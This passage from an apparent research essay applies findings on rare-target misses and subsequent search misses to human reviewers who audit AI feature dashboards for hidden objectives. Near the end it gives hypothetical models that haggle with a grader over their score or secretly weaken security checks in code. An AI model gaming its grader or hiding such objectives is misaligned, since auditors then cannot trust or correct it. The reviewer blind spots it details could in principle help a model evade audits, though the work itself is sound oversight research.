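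The best-supported explanation is that people adopt a stricter criterion when targets are rare, if "criterion" covers deciding where to look as well as deciding what one is looking at. Slips and early quitting cause additional misses in fast tasks. The relative importance of these causes may differ for text, because a dashboard fits on one screen and has a label at the top. A reviewer will seldom overlook a whole page the way a screener overlooks a knife, and is more likely to read the label and stop there.

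### What an ideal reviewer would do

A stricter criterion may not even be a mistake. Suppose that a reviewer knows the prevalence p, and that each outcome has a known value or cost. A dashboard gives the reviewer an impression x of how suspicious it is, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. Flagging is the better choice if

P(dangerous | x) × (value of a hit + cost of a miss) > P(harmless | x) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm)

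The left side is what the reviewer stands to gain by flagging: if the feature is dangerous, a flag scores a hit and also avoids a miss. The right side is the equivalent gain from passing. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the feature is dangerous, given x, are p/(1 − p) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often dangerous features give the impression x than harmless ones do. The reviewer should therefore flag whenever the likelihood ratio exceeds

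β = ((1 − p)/p) × (value of a correct pass + cost of a false alarm)/(value of a hit + cost of a miss)

For two bell curves of equal width, centered at −d′/2 and +d′/2, the likelihood ratio at x is e raised to the power d′x. It equals β where d′x = ln β, so the best criterion is

c = ln β / d′

If the stakes are equal, the second fraction is 1 and only prevalence matters. For a reviewer with d′ = 2, the miss-rate formula from the first section then gives:

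| Prevalence | β | Best c | Share of targets the ideal reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.1 | 54% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.3 | 90% |
| 0.19% | 526 | 3.1 | 98% |

In the first section's pile of 1,000 dashboards, this ideal reviewer finds about one of the ten targets and raises a false alarm in about half of such piles. The reviewer makes between nine and ten errors on average, compared with ten for flagging nothing and 159 for the reviewer who kept c at 0. Minimizing total errors therefore means missing about nine of the ten dangerous features.

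An audit has a different aim. If getting a dangerous feature right matters 99 times as much as getting a harmless one right, the weighting cancels the prevalence, β returns to 1, and the best c is 0. The ideal reviewer then misses 16% of the targets. If the ratio is 1,000 to 1, the best c is about −1.2, and the reviewer misses fewer than 2% of the targets but flags 56% of the harmless dashboards. Reviewing then rules out too few dashboards to help much, so the team would do better to spend its money on a second filter or on anything else that raises d′.

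With constant stakes and a d′ of 3.7, an ideal observer would raise c by about 1.0 as prevalence fell from 50% to 2%. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers raised it by about 0.8, so relative to their own starting point, their caution increased somewhat less than the ideal observer's would. However, this comparison treats their slips as if they were decisions.

Much of the low-prevalence effect therefore looks like a reasonable response to rarity by people who act as if a miss and a false alarm were about equally bad. Fleck and Mitroff told their volunteers to treat the tools as dangerous and not to miss any, but nothing bad happened when they missed one. Wolfe points out that in cancer screening and airport security, avoiding a few false alarms does not easily make up for missing more targets, and the same is surely true of an audit for hidden objectives. Reviewers, however, feel the effort wasted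 on following up false alarms more directly than the harm from misses, which falls on the institution.

That defense applies only to the criterion. A person who reaches for the correction key a second after answering did not choose to miss the target, and neither did one whose attention had wandered. Quitting early is harder to classify. More time on one page leaves less for the next, so moving on can make sense, but only if the reviewer has a fair idea of how long subtle targets take to find.

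The formula also requires a reviewer to know p. Nobody knows p in an audit, so reviewers have to guess it from what they have seen so far, and people who do this can do the opposite of what the low-prevalence effect predicts.

### When rare targets make people less strict

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. After 200 dots, the researchers made blue dots rarer for some participants, who then began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. Participants for whom the mix stayed the same did not change their answers.

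The effect was hard to prevent. It occurred even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, when the change was sudden, and when they told people to be consistent and paid them for it. When blue dots became more common instead, people's idea of blue narrowed. Levari and colleagues found the same widening with 800 computer-generated faces that ranged from threatening to harmless, and with 240 written research proposals, which participants judged as if they sat on an ethics board. As clearly unethical proposals became rare, people rejected more of the ambiguous ones. Rarity therefore led to more flags in the task that, of all those in this section, is closest to reading dashboards, because it involves reading short descriptions and picking out the worrying ones.

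In signal detection terms, people lowered their criterion when Wolfe's results suggest they should have raised it. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) traced the difference to feedback in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*. They reused the blue and purple dots and cut the share of blue ones from 50% to 10% after 200 trials. Each person did the task twice, once shown the correct answer after every response and once without feedback. People became stricter about what counted as blue when they got feedback and less strict when they didn't. Their d′ stayed about the same in both cases. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results.

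Lyu and colleagues suggest that people keep track of whatever information they have. Someone without feedback notices only their own answers. If their "yes" answers become rare, they may suspect they are missing targets and start saying "yes" more often. Someone with feedback can count their mistakes. When targets are rare, most mistakes on borderline items are false alarms, so they say "yes" less often.

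Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, found a similar split in visual search. His volunteers looked for a T among Ls, with targets in 80% of displays in some blocks and 20% in others. With feedback, they missed more targets in the 20% blocks and gave up sooner on displays without one. Without feedback, their misses and search times didn't change reliably, but they made more false alarms when targets were rarer. In the experiments Caruso and colleagues pooled, feedback after every trial increased the shift towards a stricter criterion by about one standard deviation. Feedback only at the end of a block made no clear difference, though all the evidence on that came from one publication.

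Feedback can't be the only factor, because people missed rare targets more often than common ones in studies by Fleck and Mitroff, Becker and colleagues, and Dewis and colleagues, none of which gave feedback. Fleck and Mitroff's result is probably explained by an on-screen notice, shown before every set of 200 trials, of whether targets would be common or rare. Feedback may work mainly by teaching people that targets are rare, in which case telling them in advance could have the same effect.

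### Reviewers who never learn whether they were right

Results from Levari, Lyu and Cox suggest that reviewers who get no feedback on either their passes or their flags will not become much more reluctant to flag features, and may become less reluctant. The risk of flagging too readily is greatest for someone who trains on examples in which half of the features are dangerous and then moves to a real queue, where dangerous features are rare, because Levari and colleagues created that kind of drop. Such a reviewer might begin by flagging features for deliberate deception and, a few hundred pages later, be flagging them for sarcasm and haggling. This would waste follow-up time but would also catch some borderline cases that a more reluctant reviewer would pass.

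Feedback during training would change the prediction. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, people who did the version with feedback first kept some of their strictness when the feedback stopped, and with the shapes, the widening did not appear. A reviewer who has practiced on rare targets with full feedback may therefore still apply a strict criterion in an audit without feedback.

Many audits will tell reviewers whether their flags were right but not whether their passes were, a condition none of these experiments tested. The reviewer in the first section would hear about the 157 false alarms but not the two misses. If people adjust to the mistakes they know about, as Lyu and colleagues propose, this partial feedback would raise the criterion faster than full feedback, which reveals at least some misses. Telling reviewers only how their flags turned out could therefore train them to miss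 more.

A less strict criterion would not help reviewers catch every kind of dangerous feature, either. People in the concept-change experiments widened a category they were already using to include borderline cases. A feature for Ptolemaic epicycles is not a borderline case of deception, so a reviewer whose standards had loosened enough to flag haggling would still miss it. The 27% detection rate in Airport Scanner may be a better guide for such features, although its players, unlike the reviewers, had a list of what to look for.

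## Does the effect hold for experts, and for judgments about text?

Most people in those experiments were volunteers or game players who searched pictures, and nothing bad happened when they missed a target. Auditors are specialists with something at stake, and they mostly read text. Researchers have tested experts in several fields, most realistically with mammographers, but they have done much less with text.

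### Cancers slipped into a clinic's ordinary work

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, secretly added 100 mammograms to a large hospital's breast cancer screening. Fifty showed cancer. Some of these were scans in which screening had caught the cancer and a biopsy had confirmed it. Others were taken a year or two before a diagnosis, and a radiologist had cleared them although the cancer was visible in hindsight. The remaining fifty came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two more years.

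The researchers gave each case a fictitious name and added the cases gradually over nine months, so the share of scans with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists with 5 to 30 years of experience shared the work, with one reader for each test case. Radiologists learned that a case was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal report about it, and none reported having recognized one. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was an experiment.

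| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Laboratory, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ (calculated from the rates above) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| c (calculated from the rates above) | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. Poor images can't explain the misses, because at least one of the six laboratory readers found each of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic, and seven of the 15 were found by all six. The pattern also held among the six people who took part in both phases, who had done 41% of the clinic readings. Still, the clinic readers missed 15 of only 50 cancers, so their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 44%.

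The bigger problem is that the two phases differed in setting as well as prevalence. One took place during real work and the other in a laboratory, where the radiologists knew they were being tested. Evans and colleagues reply that nobody can run the ideal experiment, because radiologists would notice at once if even 10% of a clinic's scans showed cancer, and a laboratory version at 1% prevalence would require them to read thousands of normal scans. They add that the radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, and that the errors changed in the same way as in other prevalence experiments.

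That is a fair answer about motivation, but false alarms also have different consequences in the two settings. Flagging a healthy woman's scan in the clinic means calling her back for more tests, which could make radiologists more reluctant to flag scans there, whatever the prevalence. However, laboratory conditions don't seem to improve radiologists' performance in general. Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008), in *The "laboratory" effect*, compared how radiologists read the same mammograms in both settings and found that on average they did better in the clinic. Rarity is therefore the most likely reason for most of the gap, though perhaps not all of it.

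### Radiologists whose accuracy did not change

In 2003, David Gur and colleagues reported that they found no prevalence effect among radiologists. Fourteen readers examined chest images for nodules, interstitial disease (affecting the tissue around the air sacs) and pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The share of images with a given abnormality ranged from 2% to 28%. The readers rated their confidence that each abnormality was present, and the researchers used these ratings to calculate the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen abnormal image higher than a randomly chosen normal one. The AUC did not change significantly with prevalence.

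A shift in the criterion can reconcile this with the mammography result. For two bell curves of equal width,

AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

and c does not appear in the formula. A reviewer with d′ = 2 has an AUC of 92% at c = 0, where the miss rate is 16%, and also at c = 1, where the miss rate is 50%. Rarity could triple a radiologist's misses without affecting the quantity that Gur's group measured.

The stricter criterion doesn't account for all the misses. If the mammographers had kept their d′ of 1.8 and only become strict enough to lower their false-alarm rate from 27% to 20%, they would have missed about 17% of the cancers, not the 30% they actually missed. The extra misses suggest that they also became worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue, but with so few cases the drop in d′ could easily be due to chance.

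*The prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, a reanalysis of Gur's data by the same group, found that readers became more confident that disease was present as it became rarer. Between the highest and lowest prevalence, the average rating for nodules rose from 15 to 20 on images without one, and from 53 to 58 on images with one. Evans and colleagues cite the reanalysis as consistent with a criterion shift, which it is, but the shift is towards flagging more, the opposite of what happened in their clinic. The steady AUC is compatible with their finding but doesn't support it.

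Readers in such studies usually get no feedback, so this may be the same widening of a category that Levari and colleagues found with blue dots and research proposals. Alternatively, people may spread their answers across the whole rating scale, and so rate a mildly suspicious image higher when the set contains few worse ones.

Radiologists' judgments seem to shift toward what they are led to expect. In *can prevalence expectations drive radiologists behavior*, one of three groups gave normal images higher confidence ratings when they expected more abnormal ones. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* (2016) used patients' clinical histories to change what 33 radiologists expected, and, as its title indicates, those who expected more disease reported too much of it. Telling audit reviewers "you will probably find nothing" may therefore produce some of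 the effect.

### Doctors outside their specialty

Expertise may also affect which way people shift. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2023), in *Hip fracture or not?*, sent doctors and medical students sets of 50 hip X-rays, of which either 80% or 20% showed a fracture. They counted radiologists, orthopedists and emergency physicians as experts, because these doctors see hip fractures at work. Everyone else, from pediatricians to students, counted as a novice. There was no time limit, and nobody could get the correct answers until they had finished. The averages were:

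| | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 80% fractures | 20% | 25% | 1.68 | −0.07 |
| Experts, 20% fractures | 24% | 22% | 1.63 | 0.05 |
| Novices, 80% fractures | 28% | 28% | 1.29 | 0.00 |
| Novices, 20% fractures | 25% | 30% | 1.32 | −0.11 |

Experts became slightly stricter when fractures were less common, and novices became slightly less strict. Discriminability hardly changed in either group. The difference between the two shifts was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but neither group's own shift was. The two sets contained mostly different X-rays, and a prevalence of 20% is not rare. These results suggest that people without experience of a task may not show the usual effect, but they are too weak to establish how large the reversal is. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* looks for the same opposite shifts among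 people who label blood cells.

Zhang and colleagues had expected novices, who had no daily experience of hip fractures, to rely on their beliefs about the experiment. Someone who assumes that about half the X-rays in a test show fractures, but finds few obvious fractures, will start to see them in the doubtful X-rays. New recruits to a safety audit may behave similarly, because they know they were hired to find dangerous features. Reviewing a few thousand dashboards would make them better at the job in most ways, but it would also teach them that nearly everything is harmless, and they should then behave more like the experts.

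### Checking identity documents

Someone reading a hip X-ray or a mammogram still has to search for a small abnormality. Checking a passport photo against a face requires almost no search, because both are in plain view, and in that respect it is closer to reading a dashboard. People still miss a larger share of mismatches when mismatches are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only one in ten was.

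In *When experience does not promote expertise*, Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021) tested whether people who check documents for a living do better than other people. More than 2,200 people took part in three experiments, and over a third of them said they had checked IDs at work for at least a year, in jobs such as police officer, border guard or bouncer. Each person judged 100 pairs of faces, with fake IDs making up 10%, 50% or 90% of them. The professionals showed the same effect as everyone else. Both groups mainly shifted their criterion, and in the first two experiments sensitivity (d′) was also lower when either kind of pair was rare. The researchers had thought that bouncers might do better than border guards, since they probably see more fake IDs, but found no advantage.

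Other studies have had mixed results. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two earlier studies that found no significant difference in how well people matched faces when mismatches were rare, though one found a shift in the criterion. The criterion shift seems to be the more dependable finding.

Face matching also helps to separate the possible causes of misses. Weatherford and colleagues report that experiments on it have consistently found no evidence that people stop looking too soon. Giving people more time to reconsider, warning them about errors and inserting bursts of frequent mismatches didn't remove the bias. So even if a dashboard were short enough for reviewers to see everything on it, they could still miss rare dangerous features because they demand too much evidence before flagging them.

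### Phishing emails

Sorting fraudulent emails from genuine ones is the nearest everyday equivalent to judging dashboards, because both involve reading a short text and deciding whether it is suspicious. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people judged 146 emails each. They passed 25% of the phishing emails as legitimate and wrongly flagged 11% of the legitimate ones. Their overall accuracy of 82% implies that nearly half of the emails were phishing, so rarity can't explain these misses. Reviewers in an audit would miss dangerous features at something like this rate even if the features were common, and any effect of rarity would add to it.

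Three studies have varied how common phishing or other email attacks are, and they disagree. Sawyer and Hancock gave students emails of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%, and as attacks became rarer, accuracy fell along a roughly logarithmic curve like the one in Airport Scanner. But the experiment had only 33 participants, as the security company Kaspersky points out in its account. Each handled 300 emails, so a person in the 1% group saw only three attacks.

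In the master's thesis *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, Wei (2023) tried to replicate the effect with real emails and more of them. Phishing made up 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% of the emails people saw, and the groups did not differ significantly in misses, criterion or sensitivity (another name for discriminability). People at the low rates saw so few phishing emails that the study could easily have failed to detect a real difference.

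In *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, Sarno and Neider (2021) found that people became worse at telling phishing from ordinary mail when phishing was rare, which is a drop in sensitivity (d′). Experiments with pictures mostly find a stricter criterion and an unchanged d′. Detection was close to chance in all of Sarno and Neider's experiments, and people were overconfident about how well they did. Persuading reviewers to flag more can correct a strict criterion, but it won't restore a lower d′. If the phishing result holds for dashboards, persuading reviewers to flag more would mostly add false alarms.

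### Approving a coding agent's work

Reviewers of model internals often judge something that already looks finished, with a machine-written label that fits the top examples. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) created a similar situation with code in *Looks Fine to Me*, where 36 people each supervised an AI agent on six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had a defect that made an automatic check fail, with a comment pointing out the problem. In the other two, the defect was silent, meaning the code passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told everyone that the check covered only basic functions.

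People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 tasks, people did more to evaluate the code than rely on the check, but they often didn't run a test that would have exposed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 23 of the tasks, people ran only general checks that, like the first two, wouldn't necessarily reveal the defect. In five others, they produced evidence of the defect and looked at it but didn't recognize what it meant.

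A reviewer can go wrong with a dashboard in the same ways. Reading ten more of the strongest examples won't reveal a danger that shows only in the weak ones. A reviewer may also read the example that matters and mistake it for noise. Skill helped with code, where self-described advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, although the groups had only seven and six people, respectively.

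Two-thirds of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* contained some kind of defect, so it doesn't test the low-prevalence effect, but one result bears on how long people stay alert. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If a single correct task is enough to make a reviewer less alert, hundreds of harmless dashboards in a row would have a much stronger effect.

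That inference is shaky. The group of 11 came from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive. The drop is also larger than a fading boost would explain. People who had not yet seen a visible failure fixed 39% of silent defects, so if seeing one gave them a temporary boost, their rate should have returned to about 39% when it wore off, not fallen to 9%. Chance probably explains some of the gap. Differences between tasks might too, since people fixed anywhere from 8% to 75% of the silent defects depending on the task, although the gap was still significant after a statistical adjustment for these differences.

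### How an X-ray differs from a dashboard

Five differences between dashboards and medical images bear on how strong the effect should be for auditors.

A radiologist knows what a tumor usually looks like, and a biopsy can confirm it. The target in an audit, "anything that would give an auditor reason to investigate", is much vaguer, which should enlarge the effect of rarity. Vague targets lower d′, and at a lower d′ the same shift in criterion causes more misses. The shift that Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers made raises the predicted miss rate from 11% to 33% at their d′ of 3.7, but would raise it from 34% to 66% at a d′ of 2. The ideal reviewer's criterion would also shift nearly twice as far at the lower d′. Face matching shows a similar pattern. In *You shall not pass*, an earlier study by Weatherford's group, rarity did more harm the further apart in time the two photos of the same person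 were taken. However, a vague category can also widen when nobody corrects the reviewer, in which case the reviewer would flag more borderline features.

A dashboard has less to search than a mammogram. A screening mammogram consists of at least four images, and a tumor could be almost anywhere in them, while a dashboard is a page of text with its parts in fixed places. This should shrink the effect by removing most of the misses in which reviewers never look at the target, but not those in which they look at it and dismiss it. The advantage disappears if the snippets are too short to judge and reviewers have to open whole documents, because they again have a lot to search and may be tempted to stop early.

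Dashboard reviewers may spend only seconds on each item, whereas Evans's radiologists took nearly two minutes per case in the laboratory. Haste should enlarge the effect. Radiologists also hurry when they expect to find little. Reed and colleagues showed 22 experienced radiologists sets of 30 chest images, always with 15 abnormal, but told them to expect 9, 15 or 22 abnormal images. *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability* reports that radiologists in two such studies spent 8 to 10 seconds on each normal image at the lowest expectation and 17 to 18 at the highest. *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, which describes one of these studies, reports no measurable change in accuracy. That result may not apply to dashboard reviewers, because half of the images were abnormal and the radiologists had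 years of practice at reading chest images quickly.

Feedback could enlarge or shrink the effect. Wolfe notes that experts in clinics and airports get partial feedback at best, and auditors may get none. Having no feedback should shrink or even reverse the effect, as it did with the colored dots, while hearing only about false alarms will probably enlarge it. In *You shall not pass*, telling people how they had done made them miss even more of the rare fake IDs, so full feedback also calls for some caution.

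A dashboard reviewer usually faces no consequences for a miss, whereas a missed cancer can be traced to the radiologist who read the scan. The low-prevalence effect should therefore be larger for dashboard reviewers. Incentives do seem to matter, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards reduce the effect.

Knowing that a target is serious may help too. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* (Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2013), ten radiologists looked for three kinds of lesion in lung scans. They missed 4.3% of bullae, which are harmless air pockets and appeared in 40% of the scans, but only 1.5% of cancers, which appeared in 2%. Novices, who didn't know which lesions were serious, missed 6.7% of bullae and 11.5% of cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant. The task was easy, because the cancers were white circles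 and the bullae black ones, and the radiologists' 1.5% is only about six misses in 400 cancers.

A radiologist who sees a white circle knows at once that it could kill someone, but a reviewer who sees a feature for epicycles has to work out that it is dangerous before its seriousness can influence them. High stakes also don't reliably prevent people from missing a target that is hard to see. The mammographers in Evans's clinic believed they were reading real patients' scans, and they missed 30% of the cancers.

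## Does finding one suspicious feature make a reviewer miss the next?

A model can have more than one problem, just as a mammogram can show more than one tumor. Radiologists noticed in the 1960s that someone who finds one abnormality in an image is more likely to miss another, which they might well have found if it had been alone. These errors are called subsequent search misses, and they account for up to a third of certain reading errors in radiology, according to a review by Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021), *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”*.

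In this research, both targets are in the same image. For an auditor, the closest equivalents are one dashboard with two meanings and one model with two problems. Finding something suspicious on one dashboard doesn't necessarily make an auditor worse at reading the next. It may even help, since the people who checked an AI agent's code fixed more silent defects right after a visible failure.

### Why researchers changed the name

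Radiologists called the effect "satisfaction of search", a name that implies readers stop looking once they find something wrong because the question feels answered. Nobody tested this explanation for about 30 years. Berbaum and colleagues then timed radiologists reading chest X-rays, after adding a conspicuous nodule to half of the images. The radiologists missed more of the original abnormalities in the images with an added nodule, but they spent just as long reading them. Eye tracking in laboratory tasks later showed that people rarely stop as soon as they find a first target. Psychologists switched to the name "subsequent search misses" because it doesn't commit them to a cause.

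Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) also found the effect outside medicine. In *Generalized "satisfaction of search"*, they ran ten experiments in which untrained people did non-medical searches, such as looking for Ts among Ls. Some Ts were easy to see and others were faint. When the two kinds were equally common, students found both on the same screen, according to Scientific American's *Airport Screeners*. They missed more of the faint ones when the easy ones were two to three times as common, and extra time helped. Rewards and expectations about the number of targets also made a difference. Fleck and colleagues concluded that the effect arises when people think a particular target is unlikely and are under pressure to be efficient, both of which are normal in an audit.

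Finding one target doesn't always make people miss the next, though. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, 12 people looked for specific objects and for anything belonging to certain categories. They missed 4% of the specific targets and 35% of the categorical ones, but finding a specific target did not clearly make them worse at finding a categorical one. Auditors, too, may miss more features because the target is vague than because they have already found one.

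### Stopping early after all

The theory behind the old name has recently regained support. In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search photographs of forests for semi-transparent faces, with up to about 30 seconds per scene. Each scene contained no face, one face or two, and when there were two, one was easy to find and the other was hard. People found 58% of the hard faces when they appeared alone, but only 48% of the same faces when the scene also contained an easy one.

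They also gave up sooner after finding an easy face. In scenes where they missed the hard face, they searched for an average of 12.8 seconds if they had found an easy one and 16.5 seconds if the hard face was the only one. The effect was smaller among people who tended to keep looking after an easy find, although the correlation was modest (−0.32). Eighteen radiologists who did the same task found 69% of the hard faces that appeared alone and 50% of those that appeared with an easy one.

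Earlier studies may have missed this because they measured the total time spent on an image, including the time spent examining and reporting the first target. Hollingworth and colleagues subtracted the reporting time in the main experiment. In a later study by Berbaum's group, which used chest scans made up of many slices, readers spent 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the others, so the total barely changed.

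Stopping sooner after finding an easy face may have been partly reasonable. In the forest experiment, 12 of the 36 scenes with an easy face also had a hard one (one in three), compared with 12 of the 24 scenes without an easy face (one in two). A hard face was therefore less likely after an easy find, and anyone who sensed this had a reason to move on. Expectations do seem to matter, because Stothart and Brockmole found that people who expected a second target searched longer after finding the first. How long an auditor should keep looking also depends on how often problems occur together, and nobody knows how often they do in language models.

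### Memory, and more of the same

Another explanation is that the first find takes up attention and working memory, which holds the few things a person is currently thinking about. Cain and Mitroff found that people missed fewer second targets if the first disappeared once they clicked on it. In a follow-up, the search ended at the first find, and the same display returned a few displays later without that target. People then found the remaining target as often as if it had always been the only one. This result fits the memory explanation, but it would also fit the explanation that people stop searching too early, because they decide afresh how long to search when the display returns.

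Other results are harder to explain by people ending their search after the first target. People often miss a second target if they look at it within about 200 to 500 milliseconds of looking at the first, while the first still occupies their attention. Clutter around a target makes people miss it more often when it is the second target, but not when it is the only one. Anxious people miss more second targets than calm people, even when they spend the same time on the image (Duke Today, 2011).

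The remaining explanation is that people start looking for more of what they have just found. The best evidence comes from Airport Scanner, the phone game about contraband, because it has dozens of kinds of target. Biggs (2017), in *Getting satisfied with "satisfaction of search"*, reports that finding one item reduced detection of a second by about 19 percentage points when the two were different and by 6.5 points when they were identical. The drop was also smaller when the items had the same color or belonged together, like guns and bullets. Adamo and Schmidt, in *The Attentional Template Theory of Multiple-target Search Errors*, propose that the first target becomes the template for the rest of the search. That cannot be the whole cause, because detection fell even when the two items were identical.

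Eye-tracking evidence suggests that second-target misses have several causes. Cain, Adamo and Mitroff sorted these misses by where people had looked. According to the summary in *Component processes in free-viewing visual search*, most happened because people never looked at the target. Others came from the burden of remembering earlier finds, and fewer from failures of recognition, poor decisions or poor search strategy. According to the review by Adamo and colleagues, people never looked at about half of the targets they missed in simple laboratory displays. In one radiology study, however, readers had looked at about 90% of the targets they missed. A tumor can resemble healthy tissue, whereas the T in a laboratory display is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it. Dashboards are probably more like X-rays in this respect.

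### Measuring the cost

Suppose an audit team plants two targets, A and B, in test dashboards. Reviewers find A on 85% of the pages where it appears alone. On 180 of the pages with both targets, they find B first, and on 126 of those (70%) they go on to find A. Finding B first seems to lower the detection rate for A by 15 percentage points. Biggs calls this comparison the baseline method and compares it with three others.

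How often reviewers find both targets isn't enough to show whether finding one makes them miss the other. If they find A on 85% of pages and B on 90%, they will find both on only 0.85 × 0.90, or 76.5%, of pages even if one find has no influence on the other. Comparing that figure with 85% would wrongly suggest that a first find lowered detection by 8.5 points. The effect can also differ between groups with similar rates. In *Great expectations*, two groups with slightly different instructions found both targets about equally often, in 56% and 53% of displays, but the measured effect of a first find differed significantly between them, because it also depends on how well each group finds single targets.

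One alternative, the dependent method, compares the 76.5% with the observed 70% and reports a drop of 6.5 points. This is a mistake, because the 70% already excludes pages on which reviewers failed to find B. In Airport Scanner, this method made it look as though finding a hip flask improved people's detection of unrelated items. The adjusted method expresses the drop as a share of the original rate, here 15 ÷ 85, or 18%. That exaggerates changes for hard targets. Players found a lone blow gun only 14% of the time, so a change of less than 8 points became a 55% change. The weighted method averages the drops for A and B according to how often people find the other target first, which is useful for an overall figure but hides differences between targets.

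Even the baseline method overstates how much finding one feature hurts detection of the next. Adamo, Cox and colleagues (2019) point out in *How to correctly put the “subsequent” in subsequent search miss errors* that people usually find the easier of two targets first. The pages where B was found first therefore leave out many on which A was easy to find, while the 85% includes both easy and hard pages.

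Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020), in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, show how to correct for this. Imagine 1,000 pages with both targets on which reviewers find B, and suppose that finding B has no effect on finding A. They also find A on 850 pages and miss it on 150. If B came first on 80% of the pages where they found both, that makes 680 pages, and the baseline method drops the other 170. It leaves 680 finds out of 830, or 82%. In general,

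expected rate = P × s ÷ (P × s + 1 − P)

where P is the rate at which reviewers find A alone, and s is the share of double finds in which B came first. The true cost in the example is therefore about 12 points, not 15. If B had come first only half the time, the expected rate would be 74% and the cost only 4 points, so the team has to record the order of the finds.

The correction eliminated a statistically significant effect in two experiments from Becker's laboratory. It shrank the effect in data from Adamo and Cox's experiment by about 40%. The effect also remained in the forest experiment, where people found 46% of the hard faces after finding an easy one, compared with a corrected expectation of 55%. Many older estimates are probably too high, but the effect is real in at least some tasks.

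In some radiology studies, readers who had already found one abnormality found fewer second ones but made as many false alarms as before, which suggests a lower d′. In others, false alarms fell too, which suggests a stricter criterion. The audit team should therefore also count the false alarms that reviewers make after a first find.

### One dashboard, two meanings

No experiment has tested for subsequent search misses on feature dashboards, so we can only infer how they would arise there. For example, a feature labeled "haggling over prices" might have its strongest examples in car dealerships and flea markets, while a weaker example shows the model bargaining with a grader over its score. A reviewer who has already understood the feature as haggling may feel that the work is done.

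In the experiments, the first find was usually a target, but here it is a harmless interpretation. After finding it, a reviewer is likely to pass the whole page, including the second meaning, whereas they would at least have flagged the page if the first meaning had been dangerous.

Stopping early is the most plausible cause, since dashboards put the strongest examples first and reading further seldom changes the verdict. Looking for more of the same could also contribute. The exchange with the grader is a kind of haggling, so a reader who expects haggling has no reason to pause over it. Memory limits should matter less because the page stays in view. Coloring the most active tokens might increase these errors. Radiologists made more of them when they used injected dyes to make abnormalities stand out, possibly because the bright areas drew their attention from the rest.

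A test would need three versions of each page: one with the familiar meaning above the dangerous one, one with only the familiar meaning, and one with the dangerous examples below stronger examples that have no obvious theme. Each reviewer would see one version. If reviewers found the dangerous meaning less often in the first version than in the third, that would confirm the effect. Most people read from the top, so s would be close to 1 and the correction small. Puzzling examples at the top might themselves make reviewers suspicious, so the test would also need harmless pages that start with such examples. Recording how long reviewers spent on the weaker examples would help to distinguish those who stopped early from those who read the crucial example and dismissed it.

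### One model, several problems

A whole audit could go wrong in a similar way, though the evidence for this is even more indirect. A model might promote a dessert brand and also, for unrelated reasons, weaken security checks in the code it writes. If the team finds the dessert objective first, it might spend most of the remaining weeks confirming it, tracing its origin and writing it up, and add only search terms about food. The limit here is staff time rather than working memory. Distracting behaviors in a blinded audit could use up time in the same way, and the team does its last searches when it is most tired.

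Biggs distinguishes searches that have to find everything, as in radiology, from foraging, in which a berry picker sensibly leaves a bush once the remaining berries take too long to find. An audit for hidden problems is meant to find everything, but a fixed budget and instructions to find "the" hidden objective push reviewers to search more like foragers. Concentrating on the first discovery can still be wise if problems tend to share a cause, just as finding bullets is a good reason to look for a gun. A serious discovery might also get the team more time and make it more suspicious of everything else, which would make reviewers more likely to find the next problem.

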